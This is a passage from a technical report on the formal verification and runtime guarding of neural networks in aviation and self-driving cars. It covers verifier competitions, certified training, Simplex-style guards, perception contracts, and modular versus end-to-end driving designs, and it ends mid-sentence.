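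Even if the network agreed completely with the table, the table could still be wrong, because its advice is only as good as the model of the two aircraft. The design therefore includes simulations that compare the behaviour of the two versions, and it comes with an assurance case of 120 elements. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) applies similar arguments to the planned joint aviation standard. Werner's *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) tries out a method for describing the operational design domain on another collision-avoidance system compressed into a network.

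### Why ACAS Xu is an easy case

A developer of ACAS Xu can look up the right advice for any situation in the table, so the training data have no missing cases or labelling mistakes. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the developer can look up the correct output in the table. When the network cannot be repaired, the system can use the table instead. Damour and colleagues point out that the authorities have also recognised the table as a standard. Collins Aerospace's altitude function, which replaces a known algorithm, probably has similar advantages.

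The small number of inputs matters just as much. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 ranges gives 3.2 million boxes. A colour image of only 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 inputs, and dividing each into two ranges gives a number of boxes almost 15,000 digits long. Each ACAS Xu input also has a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe "an intruder near and to the left" as a few ranges of numbers, while no comparable ranges of pixel values describe a pedestrian.

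The brake's deciding module would be another favourable case if a developer replaced it with a network, because the stopping-distance formula specifies it completely. The formula contains the square of the speed, while most verifiers work with straight-line limits, but the developer can get around this by dividing the speed into bands 0.1 m/s wide. For each band, the verifier has to prove two things:

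- The network brakes whenever the gap is at or below the braking threshold for the band's highest speed.
- It does not brake when the gap is at least 2 metres above that threshold.

Between the two limits, either answer is acceptable. Without that slack, the requirements for neighbouring bands would contradict each other at the speed where the bands meet. Covering speeds up to 50 m/s takes 1,000 such queries, each about a network with only two inputs. If all of them succeed, the network meets a specification almost as strict as the original. But this network has no obvious advantage over one line of SPARK, so the approach makes sense only where a network saves memory or time, as in ACAS Xu.

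### What the tools could prove in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost and limit the time for each query. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its main track, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. The table gives the best tool's results on several sets of problems. The 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

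| Task | Parameters | Typical property | Time per query | Proved | Counter-examples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (2026) | 13,000 | Right advice in a region | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part (2026) | 60,000–262,000 | Small sensor changes have a limited effect | about 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Images in 100 categories (2026) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
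| Images, small transformers (2025) | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Images, VGG-16 (2025) | 138 million | Same, for one pixel up to all of them | about 20 min | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The largest network was easier to verify than the smallest image classifiers, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of neurons that can switch between on and off within the input region matters more. If only one pixel varies slightly, most neurons don't switch, and the network is nearly linear. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

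The proportions are weak evidence about ordinary images. The organisers want hard problems, so the people who propose them often remove the cases that a simple method can prove. For the transformers, they also removed nearly all the images for which an attack found a counterexample.

### Errors in the verifiers

A proof tool for ordinary software can produce a proof that a small, separate program checks. Most neural network verifiers report only a result, without a proof that can be checked. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but if a verifier wrongly reports that the network meets the requirement, the error can go unnoticed.

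In 2025, a set of 50 problems tested whether verification tools would claim false proofs. Every problem had a hidden counterexample, yet NeuralSAT claimed proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN in the main track. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. The competition's organisers eventually aim to require proofs that another program can check.

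Rounding causes subtler errors. Many verifiers use a model of the network in exact real arithmetic, but the processor that runs the network rounds every result. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct result. A developer can reduce the risk by proving a property slightly stricter than the one needed, by a margin larger than the possible rounding error. This works only if the network satisfies the stricter property everywhere in the region.

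### Building the guarantee in

A developer who expects to verify a network can design and train it to make the proof easier.

The most direct way is to constrain the output layer. If the toy network ended with *y* = ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂), its output could never be negative, whatever its parameters, so no verifier would be needed. The last layer of a classifier usually works this way already, turning any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Similarly, if a network uses only ReLU neurons and has no negative weights, raising an input can never lower the output. A designer could use this to ensure that a higher speed never leads to weaker braking.

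For the motorway networks that Cheng and colleagues studied, a last layer could cap the sideways speed towards an occupied lane. The proof would depend on the layer having a reliable input for whether the lane is occupied. Some constraints also leave the network little to do. A last layer that forces braking whenever the gap is below the stopping distance has to calculate that distance, so it does the safety-critical work itself, and a guard outside the network could do the same.

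Certified training changes the loss function instead. Ordinary training reduces the loss at each example. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere near the example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Here δ is a change to the input that alters each value by at most ε. Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so the computer replaces it with a bound like the ones for the toy network. The bound is a formula in the parameters, so gradient descent can lower it.

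The method can change the outputs of a network that already satisfies the property. The toy network's interval bound of −1 comes entirely from the weight on *h*₂, so training on that bound would shrink the weight and change the outputs. Image classifiers trained this way also lose accuracy. The next table gives results for networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no change up to ε alters the label.

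| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | 2 steps of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 categories, wider network | 2 steps of 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 categories | 8 steps of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 categories | 1 step of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network is more accurate on the first task but has a lower certified accuracy, partly because more of its queries timed out. If all the unsettled images were safe, its certified accuracy would be almost 75%, compared with about 73% for the narrower network. A developer who needs proof might therefore choose a network that is less accurate on ordinary images.

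A third approach alternates between training and verification. The developer trains the network, runs the verifier, adds any counterexample to the training data with its correct output, and trains again. Suppose the toy network's output were *y* = *h*₁ − 1.5*h*₂. The verifier would find the counterexample *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, where *y* = −0.5. If the target output is 0, one gradient step of size 0.5 on only the two output weights changes the formula to *y* = 1.25*h*₁ − 1.25*h*₂. This is 1.25 times the original network's output, so the earlier proof applies and *y* is never negative.

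The same step raised the output at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 from 2 to 2.5. The verifier would not flag this change, because 2.5 satisfies the property, but 2 may have been the right braking force. The loop protects only the behavior that the developer has specified. It may also never finish, since each repair can create new counterexamples. Retraining makes the old test results out of date, but a verifier can prove the stated properties again for the new parameters, sometimes within minutes.

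Yang and colleagues used such a loop to train networks that act as safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. The certificate marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state in the allowed range obeys the safety limits and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Their competition problems include networks from before and after this extra training. In 2026 the best tools proved six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples for the other six.

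### Are these networks correct by construction?

A constrained output layer is correct by construction for the property it enforces. The developer proves the property from the design before training, and training cannot break it.

Certified training partly resembles Dijkstra's method, because it develops the network and the means of proving it together. But a gradient step can make a previously true property false, so the guarantee comes only from verifying the finished network. There is no guarantee for images that the verifier cannot settle. The loop of training and verification is closer to ordinary debugging, with a verifier in place of the tests, although its result can be as certain as a proof about SPARK code.

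In all three cases, the property usually covers only part of what the network must do. For example, a network that never outputs a negative braking force may still brake at the wrong time. The Praxis teams also proved selected properties, but they had a specification for the rest of the program.

### Small changes to an image

For networks that process images, almost all the proofs concern robustness. Around one image *x*, the property is

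$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{whenever } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The robustness formula is easy to state because it needs no definition of a pedestrian. It only compares the network's outputs on nearby images, which limits what it can establish. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the formula for every image. Developers therefore usually check robustness only around images that the network labels correctly, and the proofs cover only those images and their close neighbours. To make claims about new images, developers have to return to statistics, with certified accuracy as the measured rate.

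The neighbourhoods are also very small. One set of competition problems covers a camera that moves inside a room, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian taking one step, or a patch of fog, changes an image by far more than 2 steps out of 255 per colour value. Checking robustness is still useful because it can reveal weaknesses that test accuracy hides. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of 45 problems about three networks that recognise traffic signs, and proved none. Two of the three networks had scored over 95% on German road signs.

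Some researchers are trying to state properties closer to a real requirement. In one set of problems, a trained generator produces a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs. It can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every picture generated from a range of inputs, including pictures that differ in thousands of pixels. In 2026 the best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left one unresolved.

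A similar proof for pedestrians would cover every picture the generator can produce. But developers also train the generator on examples, and it may be unable to produce a picture of a person in a wheelchair at dusk. They would need data from real streets to show that its pictures include the kinds of people a car will encounter.

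## Can specified software make a learned component safe to use?

Developers who cannot prove that a network recognises every pedestrian can still try to build a car that stays safe when the network is wrong. They usually add a guard, a separate component that checks the network's output at run time and overrides any unsafe output. If engineers write the guard as ordinary specified software, they can prove that it meets its specification, as they could for the braking function.

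### Guard the network or assure it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives. In the dependability perspective, engineers guard the network with simpler components that they can assure by conventional methods, and the safety case does not rely on the network. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to assure the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Many real designs fall between the two.

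They favour the first because confidence beyond what testing can provide has to come from understanding how the software works, which they consider currently impossible for networks. With a good guard, the safety argument needs only weak assumptions about the network. Engineers of critical systems have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin similarly. They also complain that researchers working on trustworthy AI often don't realistically assess what harm a system could do and how much confidence is needed as a result.

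In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". They want regulators to look at the deployed system and its application instead of the model alone, and to require or reward external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms where the risk is high. They want developers to provide interfaces that let others attach their own checks. They end by urging engineers to stop trying to align AI models, which goes further than their own analysis supports. In their longer report, they accept that many guards need learned perception and that both perspectives are therefore necessary.

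One argument for assuring the network itself is that a guard can prevent only the hazards it can detect, and if detecting them takes a network, somebody has to assure that network. Another is that simple guards intervene crudely, so a car that relied on one to correct a poor network would brake hard and often. A third is that verifiers can now prove many of the properties a guard would otherwise enforce, at least for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept this for small networks but not for networks that interpret camera images.

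### A guard at work

Suppose a learned controller sets a car's acceleration ten times a second, and a stationary obstacle is ahead. The backup is the emergency brake from the earlier examples, which takes 0.2 seconds to act and then slows the car at 6 m/s². In each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes an acceleration for the next tenth of a second.
2. The guard calculates what the speed and the gap would be at the end of that time.
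3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the car from there with 2 metres to spare.
4. If so, the guard passes the proposal on. If not, it discards the proposal and the backup brakes.
5. The learned controller gets control back once its proposals pass the check again.

The safety envelope is the set of states from which the backup can still stop the car. In the table, the controller fails to detect the obstacle and keeps accelerating at 2 m/s².

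| Gap now | Speed now | Gap after the proposal | Speed after | Gap needed | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.00 m | 15.0 m/s | 24.49 m | 15.2 m/s | 24.29 m | Allow |
| 24.49 m | 15.2 m/s | 22.96 m | 15.4 m/s | 24.84 m | Refuse and brake |

The car then stops 2.2 metres from the obstacle. If the guard had checked only the current state, it would have allowed the second proposal too, because 24.49 is more than 24.29. The car would have stopped with about 0.1 metres to spare.

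The proof is a short induction. The car starts inside the envelope, and every proposal that the guard allows keeps it there. When the guard refuses a proposal, the car is still in a state from which the backup can stop it. The proof holds whatever the network outputs, even random numbers. A developer can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof, although the guard may then intervene more or less often.

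The proof assumes that the guard receives the correct gap and that the tyres can deliver 6 m/s². The network's software must also be unable to delay the guard or overwrite its memory.

This arrangement is widely known as the Simplex architecture, which control engineers described in the 1990s as a way to safely upgrade the software of a running system. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) uses "Simplex" for designs that shut down after a hazard, and "runtime assurance" for designs in which a trusted system takes over and later hands back control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also uses "Simplex" for the second kind.

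Automatic emergency braking is a guard in everyday use, though it usually guards a human driver. A guard's protection can be narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at intersections. Nuclear plants use several layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds safety limits. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, and the limitation system prevents many expensive shutdowns.

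### How much a guard reduces the failure rate

An accident requires the controller to make a dangerous error and the guard to miss it:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{controller errs}) \times P(\text{guard misses the error} \mid \text{controller errs})$$

If the controller errs once in 10,000 uses and the guard misses one in a thousand of those errors, the joint rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The second factor is the probability that the guard fails given that the controller has erred, which can be much higher than the guard's overall failure rate. Suppose both components use the same camera network. When the network misses a pedestrian and the controller therefore accelerates towards them, the guard receives no report of the pedestrian either. If this makes the guard miss one controller error in ten, the joint rate is 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher.

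Engineers call a shared perception error that defeats both the controller and its guard a common-cause failure. Improving the guard's own logic hardly helps. If 10% of the controller's errors come from shared perception, and the guard misses all of those and one in a thousand of the others, it misses 10.09% in total. A guard with ten times better logic would still miss 10.01%. Halving the share of errors that come from perception would nearly halve the accident rate.

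It takes a lot of testing to establish that two components fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses at most one error in a thousand, a developer needs to see it catch 3,000 controller errors without missing any. If the controller makes one error per 10,000 uses, collecting them takes 30 million uses, the same number needed to show a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁷ directly. The developer could inject 3,000 artificial errors instead, but they would have to resemble the controller's real errors.

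There is also little reason to expect failures to be independent, because some situations are hard for any perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a pedestrian whom another car threw under the wheels of a driverless taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such a case. They accept that different components together are generally more reliable than one, but object to multiplying their failure rates.

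The guard also has to avoid false alarms. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, this happens about once every 28 hours of driving.

### When the guard has to see

A guard requires a description of how the world behaves and information about its current surroundings. Engineers can write down the description, for example as the formula for stopping distance. The information is easy to get for some systems. For example, a guard can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace by using a conventional navigation system to locate the drone and a conventional guidance system to bring it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

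A car in traffic has no such luxury. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, of which these are the main types:

| Design | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| No guard | No assurance |
| Guard that uses the main system's perception | No assurance, because both fail together |
| Guard with its own learned perception | No assurance unless the system compares the two |
| Guard that uses one picture built by several different perception systems | Weak assurance |
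| Simple backup with conventional sensors | Assured, but its interventions may be crude |
| Simple backup plus a guard with learned perception | Assured, with fewer crude interventions |

Some published safety rules for self-driving cars, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, belong in the second row. They check each planned manoeuvre against the positions of nearby road users, but the check leaves out any pedestrian who is not on the main system's list.

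In the last row's design, a learned guard is useful even though it shares some of the network's weaknesses. If it catches nine errors in ten, the backup has to intervene only a tenth as often, and a car that would brake violently every week could do so every ten weeks instead. That catch rate is useless as evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁷, so the safety claim depends on the backup.

The backup must then catch every remaining dangerous error, which is hard for a simple radar and brake. Bloomfield and Rushby point to a US study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead addresses only some of them. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision. They suggest separate backups for narrow conditions, such as motorway driving or city traffic, and a selector to choose between them. The selector may itself need a neural network, though its task is much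 simpler than finding pedestrians.

A guard's perception can be simpler than the main system's because it needs to make fewer distinctions. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that treated every detection as an obstacle would not have needed to classify her. But it would also need a way to avoid braking hard for steel plates and drifting cardboard boxes.

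### Hybrid design and contracts for perception

Sifakis and Harel reach a similar division of labour from a different starting point. They argue that traditional engineering cannot cope with the complexity of an autonomous vehicle's surroundings, partly because developers must know all the requirements at the start. End-to-end learning copes better, they argue, but gives too little reason for trust. They therefore advocate hybrid design, in which networks handle perception and specified software makes the decisions where possible. Engineers can state exactly the goal of avoiding a collision in the next few seconds and prove things about it, but this is harder for overtaking or crossing a junction.

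Sifakis and Harel propose proofs by "relative verification", which verifies the conventional parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. This still requires a definition of "correct" for a learned part, which they expect to be a statement about probabilities.

A perception contract is one way to supply it. For each true state of the world *x*, such as the real gap to the car in front, the contract gives a set *M*(*x*) of readings that the perception system may report. It must satisfy two conditions:

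$$\text{conformance: } h(x,e) \in M(x) \qquad\qquad \text{correctness: } f\bigl(x, g(y)\bigr) \in R \ \text{ for every } y \in M(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*, *e*) is what the perception system reports in state *x* and environment *e*, such as fog. *R* is the set of states that the controller *g* must keep the system within, and *f* gives the next state. Both conditions must hold for every *x* in *R*, and conformance must also hold in every environment that the contract covers. An engineer can prove correctness with conventional methods, because it concerns only the controller and the physics. Conformance depends on the network and the environment, so the evidence for it comes from data.

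While driving, the car can also use the contract in reverse, to infer the range of possible true gaps from a reading. Suppose perception may report a gap up to 2 metres too short or 1 metre too long. A reading of 24.5 metres then means that the true gap is between 23.5 and 26.5 metres. At 15 m/s the braking function must act at 23.75 metres. A cautious design would therefore brake, because the true gap could be as short as 23.5 metres, even though the reading alone would not have triggered braking.

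Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this idea in a driving simulator. A car had to follow another car and stay in its lane, using two networks to find the car ahead and the lane markings. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the networks. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the corrected journeys by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

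| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

By the method's theorem, the corrected car stays safe if the networks conform to the contract. Miao and colleagues found that the contract had failed in all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. They had built the contract by training another network on 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, and on test data it included the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof is sound, but its main premise was false for the other 8.8%. The wide differences between controllers also suggest that evidence for one controller is weak evidence for another, even when both use the same perception.

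A contract can allow for errors instead of excluding them. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a detector finds an obstacle at each distance and express the result as a range, such as 85% to 92%. A program called a model checker then calculates the highest probability of a collision that those ranges allow. The researchers proved that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate the car's safety, and applied the method to a simulated emergency brake. The guarantee depends on having enough labelled data from the conditions in which the brake will operate.

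### Proving a system that contains a network

When the network has only a few inputs, a developer can replace the statistics with proof. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the task in two:

$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for every } f:\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi\bigl(W(S(f))\bigr)$$

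*N* is the network, *S* the conventional software around it and *W* a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety requirement for the whole system, and ψ is a property of the network alone. A network verifier proves the first statement. The second statement is that any controller with property ψ makes the system safe, and people prove it with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

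Their simplest example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, *s*ₜ and *s*ₜ₋₁, and outputs a change in sideways speed, *c*. The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 units, and the wind never changes by more than 1 unit per step. The car must stay within 3 units of the middle of the road. Without steering or a change in the wind, it would repeat its last sideways movement, so its next position is

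$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + c + d$$

where *d* is the change in the wind. The property that the verifier must prove is

$$|c + 2s_t - s_{t-1}| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |s_t| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_{t-1}| \le 3.25$$

In other words, the network's output must be within 1.25 of the ideal correction, which is *s*ₜ₋₁ − 2*s*ₜ. Substituting this into the first formula cancels the old positions and leaves only the errors. The two sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25, the network less than 1.25 and the wind at most 1. The total is therefore less than 3, and the car stays on the road. Its next reading is within 3.25, so the property applies again, and the same argument covers every later step.

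A developer who retrains the network only has to rerun the verifier. But the proof leaves no margin for error in its assumptions. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same sum would be 3.75 and the proof would fail. In a real car, the position might come from a camera and another network, and the 0.25 limit would then be a perception contract that nobody had proved.

The team also proved the safety of a continuous system, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network receives the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceed a safe limit. The proof that this prevents an overdose takes about 1,200 lines. It treats the body as a single volume of blood, assumes known rates of absorption and elimination,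 and requires the device to wait until the last dose has peaked. The proof covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy the property but leave the infection untreated.

In both examples, the theorem prover accepts the verifier's result without checking it. This is a weakness because some network verifiers have reported false proofs. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import results in a form that at least one of the provers can check.

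### Mixing proofs with tests

In most systems, engineers can prove some parts correct but can only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines both kinds of evidence, along with stated assumptions, into one assurance case that assigns a probability to its top-level claim.

Their emergency brake uses the median of three measurements of the distance to the car ahead, which come from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are accurate. The median lies between those two readings or equals one of them, so it is also accurate, however wrong the camera's reading is.

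The guarantees cover 35% of the simulated situations, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the guarantees for its position sensors covered 53%.

| After 8 hours of simulation | Testing the whole system | Proofs plus testing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake keeps its distance | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |
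| Drone keeps clear of wall and ground and makes progress | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% |

The limits on the failure rate fell to about 64% and 49% of their former values, close to the shares of situations left to testing. This is because, when no test fails, proofs covering 35% of situations reduce the limit from 3/*n* to 0.65 × 3/*n*. Reducing the limit a thousandfold would require proofs covering 99.9% of situations. Even the better result for the brake allows failure in more than one situation in twenty, far above the 10⁻³ that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance.

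The braking study used no real sensor or trained network. Its simulated camera reported the true distance plus a little random noise, and the study assumed the makers' guarantees and the strength of the brakes. The results support the method of combining evidence but don't establish that a particular brake is safe. The tool makes its assumptions visible, which is uncommon. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offer guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. The papers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural networks.

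### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to far more capable systems, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their framework has three parts, all of which the crosswind car has on a tiny scale. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

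Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, because they think developers don't understand learned systems well enough to guarantee their safety. Sifakis and Harel had already argued in 2023 that formally verifying an autonomous system's overall behaviour is not feasible. Vehicles come and go, and when the number of components varies, verification methods that work for a fixed set run into problems that no algorithm can solve in general. Vehicles that are individually safe can also fail together, as when four cars arrive at a four-way stop and each waits for the others.

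The effort of writing proofs is now a weaker objection to this approach. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for their emergency brake by hand. An AI coding agent wrote the proofs for the drone, a problem of similar complexity, in a few minutes, and the proof checker accepted them. But writing proofs faster does not establish that the world model is right. Michael Jackson's objection to proofs about software is stronger here because the model has to cover much more of the world.

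A developer can make the world model cautious by allowing for unlikely behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian in the model, standing 2 metres from the car's path, can step into it at 3 m/s, which takes 0.67 seconds. The car is then provably safe only if, at every moment, it can either stop before it reaches the pedestrian or get past within 0.67 seconds. With the brakes from the earlier examples, and ignoring the car's length, this is possible only at speeds up to 5.6 m/s, so the car would have to pass everyone standing near the kerb at 20 km/h or less. A world model in which pedestrians usually stay where they are would allow normal speeds, but the proof would no longer cover a pedestrian who steps out.

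## Does end-to-end driving give up evidence that a modular design provides?

A self-driving car has to brake, steer, merge and give way. Developers build the driving software as a chain of separate modules or as a network trained to turn sensor input into driving commands, so researchers can compare the two designs on the same task.

### From separate modules to a single network

In a modular driving system, perception turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of nearby objects. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Sifakis and Harel divide planning into two steps. The first selects compatible goals, such as avoiding a collision and finishing an overtaking manoeuvre, and the second calculates the commands that achieve them. The whole chain repeats about every tenth of a second.

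An end-to-end system uses examples to learn the whole mapping from sensor input to driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early one, ALVINN, from 1989. Its network had 29 hidden neurons and computed a steering direction from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and laser readings. Later systems use far larger networks to imitate recorded human driving. They also need the route as an input, because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the car is going.

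Most current research systems fall between these two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end if its developers train it as a whole for the final driving result, even if it has recognisable parts. UniAD, for example, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all organised around the final plan.

| Design | What the training adjusts | What engineers can examine |
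|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Each learned module for its own task | Every interface |
| Modules trained jointly | All modules for the final path as well | The interfaces, though their meaning may drift |
| One network with side outputs | Everything together | Side outputs, which the driving command need not depend on |
| Direct sensor-to-command network | Everything together | The command |

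A developer can add a rule-based check on the final path to any of the four.

A typical loss function for jointly trained modules is

$$L = L_{\text{plan}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{detect}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{predict}}$$

Here *L*<sub>plan</sub> measures errors in the path, the other two terms measure errors in the object list and the predictions, and the developer chooses the weights λ. In separate training, the gradient of the path error stops at the interface. In joint training it reaches the detector, and only the other terms keep the object list accurate. Suppose that misreporting some distances would lower the path error by 0.10 and raise the detection error by 0.04. With λ₁ = 1, the total would fall by 0.06, so training would favour misreporting. With λ₁ = 3, the total would rise by 0.02, so training would favour correct distances. An engineer who reads the object list of a jointly trained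 system therefore needs to know how heavily training penalised errors in it.

### The evidence at stake

A modular system can fail because a module breaks its contract or because the contracts together were not enough. This gives a simple bound:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \sum_i P(\text{module } i \text{ breaks its contract}) + P(\text{all contracts hold but the system fails})$$

Engineers can work on each term separately, and their evidence about the planner remains valid if they retrain the detector. After an accident, they can compare the recorded object list with the scene to see whether perception or planning was at fault. The last term covers cases like the car that hit an obstacle at high speed although its sensor, braking function and brakes all met their contracts. Module tests cannot measure this term, so a modular car also needs tests of the whole system.

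With a direct sensor-to-command network, developers can estimate only the left side of the formula. They can't prove the planner correct, and they lose most of their ability to locate a fault. No modular design has a proof that the car recognises pedestrians, so they don't give that up. Perception is probably the largest term in a modular car's sum, and the evidence for it comes from test statistics in both designs.

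Advocates of end-to-end training argue that the interfaces between modules cause failures. Guan and colleagues point out that developers may tune a detector to a score only weakly related to good driving, and that planners may receive delayed or simplified descriptions that omit useful information. For example, suppose a detector lists only objects scoring above 0.5. A shape at the kerb scores 0.4, so it never reaches the planner, and the car doesn't slow down. A jointly trained system could learn to slow down a little. But a modular system could do so too if its interface passed on the score, so this is partly an argument for richer interfaces.

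It is harder to defend modular design against the argument that end-to-end training optimizes the final result. Training a detector separately may penalize it as much for missing a person far from the road as for missing one in front of the car. Training the detector on the path error as well puts a larger penalty on mistakes that would change the path.

There is only weak evidence that end-to-end networks cope better with rare scenes, for which nobody has written a rule, though some developers also expect this. Kapse lists rare situations among the weaknesses of end-to-end learning, and Guan and colleagues still count behaviour in rare, dangerous situations among the field's main concerns. Networks that imitate human driving learn from recordings that contain few examples of a car drifting out of its lane. After a small mistake, such a network receives inputs unlike its training data, and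 its next mistake may be larger. Some developers add artificial deviations to the recordings so that the network also learns to recover.

### Where the companies stand

Tesla and Wayve promote end-to-end driving. Mobileye, whose engineers devised the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, has favoured combining learned components with explicit rules. An assessor can learn little about the safety evidence from these labels. The assessor would need to know which parts the company trains jointly, whether the path depends on the readable intermediate outputs, and whether a separate check can reject a path and, if so, whether that check has its own perception. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems from their survey when the technical details were insufficient for comparison.

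Waymo's system can produce at least one readable intermediate judgement and act on a human's answer to it. In January 2026 one of its cars stopped behind a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Sifakis and Harel's 2023 description of Waymo's and Nvidia's systems as based solely on end-to-end machine learning is therefore too simple for Waymo. The exchange does not show how much of the rest of the system Waymo trains as a whole.

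### Four modular autopilots at a junction

Researchers can examine open autopilots much more closely. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four modular autopilots in simulation: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL.

A simulated test can be unfair if it puts the car where nothing could prevent a crash. Li and colleagues avoided this by calculating, for each test, whether a safe manoeuvre existed. The tested car approaches a point where its route meets a road with priority. Another car is arriving on that road at the speed limit, and a third stands still beyond the meeting point. The tested car may go first only if

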